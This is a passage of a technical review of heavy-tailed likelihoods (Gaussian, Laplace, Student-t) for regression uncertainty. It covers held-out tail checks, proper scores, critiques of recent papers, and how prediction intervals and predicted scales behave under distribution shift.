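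*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that uncertain examples are learnable and goes further than $\beta$-NLL in weighting them. Its data have many examples with common labels and few with rare ones, such as photographs of very old people in age estimation. (The paper calls the rare labels the "tail", which is unrelated to the tail of a density.) The method multiplies the squared error by $1+w(y)\,\hat\sigma(x)$, where $w(y)$ is larger for rarer labels and a stop-gradient holds $\hat\sigma$ constant. An uncertain, rare example therefore has more influence on the fit than under squared error, whereas a Student-t likelihood reduces the influence of a large residual. The method gave the best results on two of three error measures for rare labels across three benchmarks. If those rare examples had been labelling mistakes, the same weights would have made the network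 fit the mistakes.

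## Checking the tail on held-out data before deployment

Training residuals can understate the errors on new data, so checking the tail requires held-out data that was not used to fit the weights, decide when to stop training or rescale the predicted spread. The main difficulty is distinguishing a tail of the wrong shape from a predicted spread of the wrong size, because the two produce similar symptoms and most of the common checks respond far more to the spread.

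### Quantile plots of standardised residuals

The simplest check is to divide each held-out residual by its predicted scale:

$$z_i=\frac{y_i-\mu(x_i)}{s(x_i)}$$

Here $s$ stands for $\sigma$, $b$ or $\tau$. If the model is correct, and $\nu$ is fixed in the Student-t case, all the $z_i$ come from one known distribution. A quantile plot shows the $i$-th smallest of the $n$ values against the $(i-\tfrac12)/n$ quantile of that distribution. If the model is correct, the points lie close to the diagonal. If they lie on a straight line with slope 2, the residuals are twice as large as predicted, so the scale is wrong. If they follow the diagonal in the middle but bend away at both ends, the assumed tail is more likely to be wrong.

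For 1,000 residuals with a standard deviation of 1, the last point on the plot should be at about 3.3 for the Gaussian, 4.9 for the Laplace and 5.3 for the Student-t with $\nu=5$. With a sample of this size, you can usually tell a Gaussian from the other two, but telling a Laplace from a Student-t depends on a few points.

A varying spread can look like a heavy tail. Suppose depth readings have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre on plaster and 3 on glass, half the readings come from each material, and the model predicts a constant spread. The pooled residuals have a kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the squared variance) of 4.9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. A Student-t with $\nu\approx7$ also has a kurtosis of 4.9, so switching to one would straighten the pooled plot, but the intervals would still be too wide on plaster and too narrow on glass. Separate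 plots for the two materials would show that their spreads differ.

### Where each outcome falls in its predicted distribution

If $\nu$ differs between inputs, the $z_i$ no longer share a distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) avoids this problem by computing $u_i=F(y_i\mid x_i)$, the probability that the model gave to values at or below the observed one. If the model is correct, the $u_i$ are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever distribution family it uses. Their histogram is U-shaped when the predicted spread is too small, because too many values fall near 0 and 1, and has a hump in the middle when the spread is too large.

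A predicted tail that is too light does not always produce a U-shaped PIT histogram. Suppose the predictions are Gaussian with the correct standard deviation, but the outcomes follow a Student-t with $\nu=5$. In a histogram with 20 bars, the two outermost bars each hold 4.4% of outcomes instead of 5%, and the two central bars are about 23% too tall, as if the intervals were too wide. With 200 bars, the outermost bars hold twice as many outcomes as they should. An ordinary PIT histogram can therefore lead a user to narrow the predicted spread when the problem is too many extreme errors.

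The PIT also compresses the tail. For a pixel predicted at 3.0 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, readings of 3.5 and 4.0 metres both give $u=1.00$ to two decimals. Converting each $u_i$ to the matching standard Gaussian quantile and drawing a quantile plot makes the extremes visible again. This works for any family and any pattern of $\nu$.

### Coverage at high nominal levels

Coverage at a single level is weak evidence about the tail. The table gives the coverage of Gaussian intervals with the correct standard deviation when the outcomes are not Gaussian.

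| Nominal level | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace outcomes | 61.5% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Student-t outcomes, $\nu=5$ | 57.6% | 91.3% | 94.7% | 97.9% | 99.2% |

Choosing the wrong distribution family barely affects coverage at 90% and 95%, the levels that most papers report. At 99.9%, however, the Gaussian intervals miss eight to ten times as many outcomes as they should. If 90% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes, the main cause is almost certainly an error in the location or scale, and a heavier tail is the wrong fix.

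Checking coverage at high levels requires many held-out outcomes. Among 1,000 independent Student-t outcomes, the Gaussian 99% intervals would miss about 21, while a correct model would miss 10, give or take 3. At 95%, the Gaussian intervals would miss about 53 and a correct model 50, give or take 7, so the difference would be too small to detect. With only 100 outcomes, the Gaussian 99% intervals would miss about two instead of one. A rough rule is to check only levels at which a correct model would miss at least ten outcomes. Errors in pixels from the same photograph tend to be correlated, so a million pixels from 50 photographs may provide little more information about the tail than a few hundred independent readings.

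### Three proper scores

Users can check one model at a time with plots and coverage, but to rank models they need a score, which should be proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Coverage is not proper. A forecaster could reach exactly 90% by predicting an infinitely wide interval for nine inputs out of ten and one that misses the outcome for the tenth.

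The NLL, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, is proper and depends only on the density at the observed outcome.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution $F$ with a step at the observed outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dt$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the units of the outcome, and for a forecast without any spread it equals the absolute error. A forecast scores well if it puts probability near the outcome, even if its density at the exact value is low. When the outcome is far from the prediction, the CRPS in every family is close to the distance between them minus a constant. If the pixel predicted at 3.0 metres reads 4.0, the CRPS is 94.4 centimetres for the Gaussian, 94.7 for the Laplace and 94.6 for the Student-t. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), by contrast, rises above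 its minimum by 50 for the Gaussian, 14.1 for the Laplace and 10.6 for the Student-t.

The interval score grades a single interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$:

$$S_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0)$$

The interval score favors narrow intervals and penalizes each miss in proportion to its distance from the interval. The penalty per unit of distance is 20 for a 90% interval and 200 for a 99% interval. The true $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles give the best expected score, so the chosen level determines which part of the tail affects the result.

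The next table compares the scores on one problem. The outcomes follow a Student-t with $\nu=5$, and the model predicts a Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation.

| Score | Average cost of the wrong tail |
|---|---|
| NLL | 0.047 per outcome (typical density 5% lower) |
| CRPS | 0.5% higher |
| Interval score at 90% | 0.2% higher |
| Interval score at 99% | 6% higher |

About 97% of the CRPS difference comes from within two standard deviations of the centre, where the Student-t has a taller peak. A lower CRPS is therefore weak evidence of a better tail. The 99% interval score or the NLL, together with coverage at high nominal levels, is more informative for a user who cares about rare large errors.

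### Comparing the NLL across families

NLL values from different families can be compared if both densities describe the same outcome in the same units. Changing from metres to centimetres adds $\log 100\approx4.6$ to every model's NLL and does not change the differences between models. A model of log-depth needs $\log y$ added to its NLL before it can be compared with a model of depth. Both losses must also include their constants. PyTorch's built-in Gaussian loss omits $\tfrac12\log 2\pi\approx0.92$ by default, which is about twenty times the increase in NLL from the wrong tail in the table above. Heavily rounded outcomes can also distort the comparison, because a very narrow density centred on a common rounded value can achieve an extremely low NLL. For these outcomes, it is safer to compare the probabilities that the models assign to the whole rounding interval.

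The more serious objection is that a few points can decide the comparison. Suppose a held-out set has 999 depth readings with exactly Gaussian noise and one Kinect fault that is off by ten standard deviations. On the ordinary readings, the Gaussian has a lower NLL than a Student-t of equal variance by 0.025 per reading, or about 25 in total. On the fault, the Student-t's NLL is lower by 39.6. The Student-t therefore has the better average NLL on the full set, but removing the fault reverses the ranking.

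Both results are correct. If the robot will face such faults in deployment, the Student-t describes its sensor better. But one event is poor evidence of how often such events happen. It helps to inspect the ten outcomes that contribute most to the difference and recompute the comparison without them. Resampling the held-out set, by whole photographs where pixels are dependent, also shows how much the ranking depends on which extreme outcomes the set happened to include.

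### Student-t likelihoods in Bayesian networks

In the broadest recent comparison, Hsia and colleagues argue for the Student-t with $\nu=5$ as a default even when the noise has another shape. They trained variational Bayesian networks, which learn a Gaussian distribution for every weight. Training maximizes the average log-likelihood under weights drawn from these distributions, minus a penalty for moving the distributions away from a fixed starting distribution. Each prediction uses repeated passes with freshly drawn weights, and the mean and standard deviation of the outputs set the location and scale of the likelihood. Because these networks do not output a scale, the results may not carry over to networks that predict one directly.

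Hsia and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data with 20 inputs and five outputs, using 30 random seeds per setting. They varied the noise distribution (Gaussian, gamma, lognormal, Student-t or Laplace), the size of the noise, the number of samples and the network. Their summary lists the Student-t likelihood as the significant winner on CRPS in 63 of 80 settings and the Gaussian in eight, with no clear winner in nine. With Gaussian noise, the Student-t won all eight settings at a standard deviation of 3, but only two at 15, where the Gaussian won four.

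They also compared the Student-t with the Gaussian on two real data sets, using nine network sizes for each. The Student-t had the lower CRPS in all nine cases for power plant output and in seven for German electricity demand. The summary lists eight for electricity demand, but in one of those the full results give 3,816 for the Gaussian and 3,844 for the Student-t. The opposite error occurs once in the synthetic results.

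A correct Gaussian likelihood should not lose to a Student-t on Gaussian noise once training has succeeded. Choosing the wrong tail of the two raises CRPS by only about half a percent, so larger gains must come from better-fitted locations and scales. For example, with one input, 3,000 samples, Gaussian noise and four layers of eight units, the mean squared error was 133 for the Gaussian and 11 for the Student-t. Training stopped once the validation loss had not improved for ten epochs (passes through the data), which happened after 38 epochs on average for the Gaussian networks and 144 for the Student-t. With 30,000 samples, both reached a mean squared error of 0.66 and a CRPS of 0.12. The Student-t seems to have helped the network through a difficult stretch of training, but its lower error is not evidence about the tail of the noise.

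Those absolute values are odd because no forecast can average a CRPS below 1.69 or a squared error below 9 against outcomes with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. Both reported values are too small by a factor of about 14, so the cause may be an averaging error that doesn't affect the rankings. The significance tests also call for caution because they measure variation between training runs. A very small $p$-value means that retraining on the same data would give the same ranking, but not that new data would.

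With only 300 samples, the ranking reversed. The Gaussian had the lower mean CRPS in 11 of 12 settings and tied in the other, even when the noise was Student-t.

Hsia and colleagues found that calibration plots hardly differed between likelihoods. Such a plot compares the observed share of outcomes below each predicted quantile with the nominal share. The cumulative probabilities of a Gaussian and a Student-t with $\nu=5$ and equal variance never differ by more than 0.04, and beyond two standard deviations they differ by less than 0.006. One would therefore expect nearly identical plots even if one of the two tails were badly wrong.

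#### The failure at two degrees of freedom

Hsia and colleagues chose $\nu=5$ after a test in which $\nu=2$ did very badly, with a CRPS of 4.54 against 0.14. This looks like evidence against very heavy tails, but it follows from their formula for the scale:

$$\tau=\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{\nu}}+10^{-5}$$

This is their variance-matching rule for any $\nu$. At $\nu=2$ the square root is zero, so $\tau$ is $10^{-5}$ whatever the network predicts. The likelihood was therefore extremely narrow, and training could not widen it. No scale can match an infinite variance, but a network that outputs $\tau$ directly could still use $\nu=2$. The test does not show how $\nu=2$ or $\nu=3$ would perform with a sensible scale. The rows for $\nu=5$ and $\nu=7$ are also identical to the last digit, including the average number of epochs, which is implausible for separately trained networks.

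#### Which likelihood ignores extreme residuals

With lognormal noise, which has a long upper tail, the Gaussian often had the lower squared error and the Student-t the lower CRPS. For example, with 10,000 samples, noise of standard deviation 15 and two layers of 64 units, the Gaussian had a squared error of 92.9 and a CRPS of 2.72, compared with 94.7 and 2.54 for the Student-t. Hsia and colleagues say this is because the Gaussian "effectively ignores extreme residuals" while the Student-t shifts its location to accommodate them.

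The gradients imply the opposite, since the largest residuals have the most influence on a Gaussian location but only a weak influence on a Student-t one. A simpler explanation that fits the same numbers is that the Gaussian location estimates the mean, which minimizes squared error. The Student-t location stays below the mean, where most outcomes are, and this improves its CRPS.

### Comparisons based on 90% intervals

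Pourkamali-Anaraki judged his Student-t networks only by the coverage and width of their 90% intervals. Besides the simulated line and the student scores, he used two small public data sets, and he repeated each experiment 20 times. For concrete strength, the median interval width with 16 hidden units was 147 for the Gaussian network and 22 for the Student-t network. For building energy needs, the widths were 41 and 7.5, and the median coverage of the Student-t intervals was 88.3%, slightly below the 90% target.

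Some of the Gaussian intervals for concrete strength reached almost to 1,000, but the samples' strengths span only 80 units. The widths therefore probably reflect a training failure, as on the student scores. Comparing the predicted standard deviations with the held-out residuals would have exposed the problem before any question about tails arose.

Pourkamali-Anaraki also trained networks to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles directly, using the quantile loss. This is equivalent to minimising the 90% interval score and requires no distribution family. On the student scores, the narrowest average width over all network sizes was 6.72 for these networks and 6.70 for the Student-t, with coverage of 89.2% and 89.6% at those sizes. The quantile networks did worse on concrete, where their coverage stayed below 90% at every size. Still, someone who needs only 90% intervals can avoid choosing a tail.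 A Student-t is worth using when the application requires 99% or 99.9% intervals, which these experiments do not cover.

### Scores and coverage in the far tail

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLévy*, did measure coverage that far out. Their model predicts a mixture of Lévy stable distributions, whose tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite except in the Gaussian special case. Most stable distributions have no usable formula for the density, so instead of minimizing the usual NLL, the network learns by matching the Fourier transform of its predicted distribution to that of the outcomes. Yang and colleagues compared it with versions of DeepAR, a recurrent forecasting network, on hourly Bitcoin returns, daily COVID-19 cases and simulated stable noise. The table gives averages over the three data sets and five seeds. Tail-CRPS is a version of the CRPS restricted to the extremes.

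| Predicted distribution | CRPS | Tail-CRPS | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.317 | 0.583 | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| Laplace | 0.302 | 0.551 | 87.2% | 94.3% |
| Student-t | 0.271 | 0.502 | 87.6% | 95.4% |
| Mixture of three Student-t | 0.266 | 0.479 | 88.5% | 96.5% |
| Lévy stable mixture | 0.293 | 0.461 | 88.9% | 97.6% |

Heavier tails helped most at the highest level, where the Gaussian missed 6.8% of outcomes and the stable mixture missed 2.4%, against a target of 0.5%. The ranking changed on ordinary CRPS, where the Student-t mixture came first. The single-component stable model had the same Tail-CRPS as the Student-t mixture (0.479), so the more familiar Student-t mixture may provide much of the stable model's advantage over a plain Student-t.

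The Gaussian also had the best PIT result of all the models, with a maximum gap of 0.091 between the distribution of its PIT values and the uniform distribution. The coverage shortfall at 99.5% can account for a gap of at most 0.063, so the measure mostly reflected the fit in the centre. A model can therefore have a good PIT summary and very poor coverage in the extremes.

None of the models reached its nominal coverage, even at 90%, where the wrong tail alone would reduce coverage only slightly for noise of moderate tail weight. This is partly because the predicted spreads were too small and partly because of the choice of test data. On the two real data sets, Yang and colleagues scored only periods selected in advance for pronounced heavy tails. This selection favours any model that always predicts wide tails, including one whose intervals would be far too wide in quiet periods. The simulated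 data were not selected this way, but they come from stable distributions, which favours the stable model. On the simulated data, the actual coverage of the 99.5% intervals was 95.3% for the Gaussian, 96.8% for the Student-t and 98.1% for the stable mixture.

The version of Tail-CRPS in this comparison also has integration limits that depend on the forecast, and Yang and colleagues list properness as one of its caveats. When the forecast affects which region is scored, a wrong distribution may get a better expected score than the true one. Fixing the region in advance, for example all losses above a set amount, keeps the score proper.

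### When each likelihood wins on its own noise

Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) report a result in *Mask2Cause* that conflicts with making Student-t the universal default. Their network forecasts several time series at once and learns which ones help predict the mean or variance of others. In one experiment with ten series, they varied only the loss and the noise, which was either Gaussian or Student-t with $\nu=5$ and the same variance. They scored the recovered links by F1, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found.

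| F1 for recovered links | Gaussian loss | Student-t loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.970 | 0.539 |
| Student-t noise | 0.495 | 0.815 |

Recovering links is a different task from predicting a distribution, so the table does not refute the CRPS results of Hsia and colleagues. The effect is also surprisingly large, given how little the two densities differ at equal variance. One possible reason is that the network's objective penalizes the number of links, and a penalty strength that suits one loss may not suit the other. Still, the experiment shows that a Student-t loss can make link recovery much worse when the noise is Gaussian.

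Muhammad and colleagues recommend the heavier tail when the data have high kurtosis. The relevant kurtosis is that of the standardised residuals. In their own series, the kurtosis of the raw values would be misleading because some links change the variance, which raises the kurtosis even when all the noise is Gaussian. A quantile plot is more reliable than sample kurtosis, which is unstable because a few values dominate it. For a Student-t with $\nu\le4$, the true kurtosis does not exist, so the sample value has nothing to estimate.

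### The limits of held-out data

Held-out data constrain the tail only about as far out as their largest errors. If none of 1,000 independent depth readings is off by more than a metre, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the rate is far lower than that under all three families, so the readings are consistent with each of them. Any claim about errors that rare depends on the assumed family or on knowledge of how the sensor fails.

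The checks also average over the inputs in the held-out set. Suppose 1% of the photographs from a robot's flats show long corridors, and its 90% intervals cover only half the readings there but exactly 90% everywhere else. Overall coverage is then 89.6%, and no one would notice the problem. If the robot moves to a warehouse where half the photographs show long aisles, and the model does as badly there as in the corridors, coverage falls to 70%. The original checks were sound and the network and sensor are unchanged, but the inputs the model handles badly are now much more common.

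Holding out whole buildings, instead of random photographs from all of them, gives some warning of this kind of failure because it tests the model in places it has not seen. The test still covers only the variety among the buildings already visited, and data collected before deployment cannot reveal sensor drift that happens afterwards.

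## What each tail does to a prediction interval after a shift

The robot's 90% intervals lost about 20 percentage points of coverage when it moved to the warehouse. A heavier tail offers little protection against such a loss at the 90% and 95% levels, because it makes large errors more probable but hardly changes the width of these intervals. The predicted scale matters far more after a shift.

### The interval for each family

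*Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), a paper on fast approximations to particle-physics calculations, derives the Gaussian interval from a two-sided p-value. The p-value of a candidate outcome $y$ is the probability, under the predicted distribution, that an outcome falls at least as far from $\mu$ as $y$ does. An interval with nominal level $1-\alpha$ contains every $y$ whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$.

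The same recipe works for any symmetric density with a single peak. For the Laplace, the p-value is $e^{-|y-\mu|/b}$, so $y$ lies inside the interval when $|y-\mu|<b\log(1/\alpha)$. The Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t intervals are

$$\mu\pm\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2),\qquad \mu\pm b\log(1/\alpha),\qquad \mu\pm\tau\,F_\nu^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)$$

where $\Phi$ and $F_\nu$ are the cumulative distribution functions of the standard Gaussian and the standard Student-t. The table gives the half-widths in standard deviations, with the variances matched as before.

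| Nominal level | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, $\nu=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.12 | 1.99 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3.26 | 3.12 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 4.89 | 5.32 |

A heavier tail does not necessarily widen a 90% or 95% interval. At equal variance, the Laplace interval is narrower than the Gaussian one up to a level of almost 91%, and the Student-t interval up to about 94%, because the heavier-tailed families put more probability near the prediction.

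Lowering $\nu$ further doesn't widen the 95% interval. Its half-width is 1.84 at $\nu=3$ and at most about 2.00 for any $\nu$. But lowering $\nu$ from 5 to 3 increases the half-width of the 99.9% interval from 5.32 to 7.46.

A common mistake hides this pattern by adding width that looks like an effect of the heavy tail. The Student-t quantile should multiply the scale $\tau$, but it is sometimes multiplied by the standard deviation instead. For $\nu=5$, this gives a 95% half-width of 2.57 standard deviations, which is 29% too wide and covers 97.9% of outcomes when the model is correct.

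*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) treats the variance and the tail as two separate corrections. A Gaussian process models the unknown function as random, with a kernel that gives the covariance between its values at any two inputs. The paper deals with kernels that assume the wrong smoothness. It first corrects the predicted variance, then takes the kurtosis $\kappa$ of the standardised residuals and replaces the Gaussian quantile with a Student-t one. Solving the kurtosis formula $\kappa=3(\nu-2)/(\nu-4)$ for $\nu$ gives

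$$\nu=4+\frac{6}{\kappa-3}$$

As $\kappa$ approaches the Gaussian value of 3, $\nu$ goes to infinity and the adjustment disappears. The estimate uses all the residuals, so it is more stable in small samples than an estimate from the most extreme 2.5%. But it can never return a $\nu$ of 4 or less, however heavy the true tail.

According to the paper, when errors are heavy-tailed, intervals built from a Gaussian quantile under-cover even if the variance is accurate on average. The earlier coverage table shows that for $\nu=5$ this matters at the 99% level but hardly at 95%.

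### When each family has its own fitted scale

The half-width table assumes equal variances, which training does not guarantee. Outliers in the training data inflate a fitted Gaussian scale much more than a Student-t one, so Pourkamali-Anaraki got narrower intervals from the Student-t. His test data came from the same distribution as his training data, so he did not test how the narrower intervals perform after a shift.

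In the earlier example of ten residuals, nine of size 1 and one of size 10, the fitted 95% half-widths were about 6.5 for the Gaussian, 5.7 for the Laplace and 3.8 for the Student-t. Suppose a shift moves the average outcome 5 units from the prediction, and outcomes vary around that average with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Coverage is about 93% for the Gaussian, 75% for the Laplace and 11% for the Student-t. The Gaussian interval does best only because one outlier had made it much too wide for ordinary outcomes. If that outlier was a recording error, cleaning the training data would remove this accidental protection.

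A narrower interval from a heavier-tailed model is therefore weak evidence about the tail itself. Hsia and colleagues show one sample of German electricity demand on which the Student-t intervals are narrower than the others, and they read this as greater confidence. Their models match the variances, so the Student-t shape could narrow the 90% interval by only 5% and would slightly widen the 95% interval. Any further narrowing at these levels must come from a smaller fitted spread.

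### A prediction that is three standard deviations off

Return to the pixel with a predicted depth of 3.0 metres and a predicted standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Suppose that after a shift the readings average 3.3 metres, still with Gaussian noise of 10 centimetres. The network may have misjudged an unfamiliar scene, or the sensor may have drifted. For an interval that extends $h$ standard deviations to each side, coverage is now

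$$\Phi(h-3)-\Phi(-h-3)$$

The second term is negligible, so the result depends almost entirely on the interval's upper end. The table uses the equal-variance half-widths and adds a Gaussian whose predicted scale doubles to 20 centimetres.

| Nominal level | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, $\nu=5$ | Gaussian, scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 9% | 8% | 61% |
| 95% | 15% | 19% | 16% | 82% |
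| 99% | 34% | 60% | 55% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 97% | 99% | 99.98% |

The upper ends of the three original 95% intervals are within 2 centimetres of each other, but the readings have shifted by 30 centimetres, so choosing another family changes coverage by at most four percentage points. Doubling the Gaussian scale raises coverage from 15% to 82%, and restoring it to 95% would require a scale about 2.4 times the original.

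At 99.9%, the Gaussian interval misses 39% of the readings and the Student-t interval misses only 1%. Someone who tests a model at this level would conclude that a heavy tail almost solves the problem after such a shift, whereas testing at 95% would lead them to think the tail is irrelevant.

Although the Laplace has a lighter tail than the Student-t, it does better at 95% and 99%. The Student-t interval is wider at only one of the four levels in the table, 99.9%.

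### A shift that only adds noise

Suppose instead that the average reading stays at 3.0 metres but the noise doubles to 20 centimetres, perhaps because the warehouse is darker than the flats. The predicted scale stays at 10 centimetres, so coverage is $2\Phi(h/2)-1$.

| Nominal level | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, $\nu=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| 95% | 67% | 71% | 68% |
| 99% | 80% | 90% | 88% |
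| 99.9% | 90% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

Doubling the Gaussian scale would restore exactly nominal coverage at every level in this case, which no change of family does. With a heavier tail, the 95% intervals still cover too little, and even the 99.9% Student-t intervals miss eight times as many readings as they should.

The same table also applies to some shifts that leave the noise unchanged. If the errors in the network's predicted mean vary from photograph to photograph, with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and a standard deviation $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ times that of the noise, the total error has twice the original standard deviation. Coverage averaged over many photographs is then the same as with doubled noise, but repeated readings for any one photograph would miss in the same direction.

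### How predicted scales extrapolate

Whether the scale grows on unfamiliar inputs depends on the type of model. Training with a likelihood loss fits the scale to the residuals on the training inputs, and nothing in that loss makes the scale increase elsewhere. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares what several types of model do beyond their training range.

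#### Neural networks

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Their output therefore consists of finitely many linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the output becomes almost linear soon after the input leaves the training range. For very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error, they proved that the slope along any straight line out from the origin approaches a constant, and that the remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In experiments with other depths, widths and learning rates, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

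The proof does not cover a scale output trained by likelihood, but the raw value of that output is also piecewise linear. Far enough out in a given direction, the raw value is $c=a+kt$, where $t$ is the distance and $a$ and $k$ are constants for that direction. If the scale is $e^c$, it grows exponentially when $k$ is positive and shrinks towards zero when $k$ is negative. For example, if the scale is 10 centimetres at the edge of the training data, then four units further out it is 74 centimetres with $k=0.5$ per unit of distance and 1.4 centimetres with $k=-0.5$. If the scale is computed with softplus instead, it grows only linearly when $k$ is positive but still shrinks towards zero when $k$ is negative.

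The data near the edge may influence the sign of $k$, but the network has no outcomes further out to correct it. This argument applies most directly when the inputs are a few numbers, such as ship speed or air temperature. A street photograph differs from a bedroom photograph in many ways at once and need not lie far out along any one direction, so the scale the network predicts for it is even harder to anticipate.

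In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) fitted Gaussian networks to a wavy curve on inputs from 0 to 10, with noise that increased with the input. The predicted mean was almost perfect inside this range and poor outside it, but the predicted variance did not increase outside the range to reflect the larger error.

A network with a smooth activation can still diverge. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit levels off in one direction and rises in the other.

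#### Trees

A tree model splits the inputs at a series of thresholds and predicts one set of values for each final group, or leaf. Every input beyond the last threshold falls into an outermost leaf, so the predicted centre and spread stop changing.

Lawal and colleagues trained models to predict the heating load of building designs with glazing ratios up to 25% and tested them at 40%, where the average load was 25.4 kWh per square metre. A quantile regression forest predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25% glazing, and its interval came from the same leaves. Intervals formed this way covered only a few percent of the new outcomes. An ensemble of five networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5, which was closer because the true trend happened to continue.

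#### Gaussian processes

With a stationary kernel, the covariance between two function values depends only on the displacement between the inputs, and with the usual kernels it fades with distance. Far from the data, the observations therefore carry no information, and the prediction returns to the mean and variance that the model assumed beforehand. For a single noiseless observation, the predicted standard deviation of the function is

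$$s\sqrt{1-\rho^2},\qquad \rho=e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

Here $s$ is the prior standard deviation, $d$ is the distance from the observation and $\ell$ is the length-scale of the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The result is $0.47s$ at half a length-scale, $0.80s$ at one and $0.99s$ at two. This growth, which ReLU networks and trees lack, stops at $s$, and the modeller chooses $s$ and $\ell$ or estimates them from training data.

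The predicted mean also returns to its prior value, which can make the prediction worse. On the heating data, Lawal and colleagues' Gaussian process predicted 21.9 at 40% glazing, further from the truth than the tree models' predictions, though its interval widened.

Intervals can also become too wide to be useful. In a task on the condition of a ship's gas turbine, Lawal and colleagues trained on speeds up to 21 knots and tested at 24 to 27. With an RBF kernel, the 95% intervals contained every outcome but were on average 1.99 times as wide as the range of outcomes in the data. Selecting the kernel on training data reduced the average width to 1.39 times the range. Both kernels are assumptions about a region without data, and the difference in width between them is far larger than the difference between a Gaussian and a Student-t interval at 95%.

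### Why the tail cannot replace a growing scale

For any family with a fixed shape, the half-width at input $x$ is

$$h_\alpha(x)=q_\alpha\,s(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is now the predicted scale and $q_\alpha$ depends only on the family and the nominal level. The interval on an unfamiliar input is therefore wider than the interval on a familiar one by exactly the ratio of their scales, whatever the family. Replacing a Gaussian with a Student-t of equal variance and $\nu=5$ multiplies every half-width by the same number: 0.95 at the 90% level, 1.02 at 95%, 1.21 at 99% and 1.62 at 99.9%. If the scale is the same in the bedroom and the street, so is the width.

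The tail also can't be identified from a single interval. A 99% Laplace interval has the same endpoints as a 99.89% Gaussian interval with the same variance. A user who only needs a wider interval can raise the Gaussian's nominal level and get the same interval.

*SteelAgent* (2026) predicts the tensile strength of steel, with 90% intervals from gradient boosting. Coverage was 91.0% on a random test set but 37.6% on data from a source absent from training, while the mean width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals across the tests. If the errors on the new source were Gaussian and centred on zero, the intervals would have to be more than three times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

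No tail can supply that at equal variance. Gauss's inequality limits how much probability a single-peaked distribution can place far from its peak. If the distribution is also symmetric, a 90% interval extends at most 2.11 standard deviations to each side, only 28% farther than the Gaussian interval. At 95% the limit is 2.98 standard deviations. Even a 95% interval at that limit would cover slightly less than half of the readings in the pixel example, where the prediction was three standard deviations off.

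A network that predicts $\nu$ for each input can also widen its intervals by lowering $\nu$. At a fixed $\tau$, a fall in $\nu$ from 5 to 2 widens the 95% interval by 67% and the 99% interval by 146%. But $\nu$ comes from another output that was never trained on unfamiliar inputs. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) tested a model of this type on artificial data. The scale and degrees of freedom of the model's Student-t predictive distribution both varied with the input, yet its uncertainty still extrapolated to "a constant, arbitrary level".

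Their remedy was to train the predicted uncertainty in regions without data. The method creates artificial inputs by moving training inputs step by step towards regions of low estimated input density. An added penalty pulls the predicted uncertainty at these inputs towards a level chosen in advance. Artificial inputs near the edge of the training data were enough to correct the extrapolation further out. The mean does not change, because the method trains it first and separately.

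Detlefsen and colleagues built the growth into the model instead, alongside a Student-t distribution. They blend the network's variance with a preset value $\eta$:

$$\hat\sigma^2(x)=(1-w)\,\sigma_{\text{net}}^2(x)+w\,\eta$$

The weight $w$ is about 0.001 at a set of reference points representing the training data and rises to 1 as the distance to the nearest reference point grows.

Both methods can widen the interval for unfamiliar inputs, but the user must decide by how much. In their simple example, Segonne and colleagues set the level to the largest noise variance in the data, which allows for noisy outcomes but not necessarily for a badly wrong mean. In the pixel example, a Gaussian would need about 5.6 times its original variance to restore 95% coverage, and the user couldn't get that number from the training data.

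### When a heavier tail is worth its width

The strongest argument for a heavy tail is that some decisions depend on rare, large errors. Suppose the robot should slow down if the chance that a wall is more than 50 centimetres closer than predicted exceeds 1 in 10,000. With a predicted standard deviation of 10 centimetres, that chance is 1 in 3.5 million under the Gaussian, 1 in 2,400 under the Laplace and 1 in 1,500 under the Student-t with $\nu=5$, so the robot slows down under all but the Gaussian.

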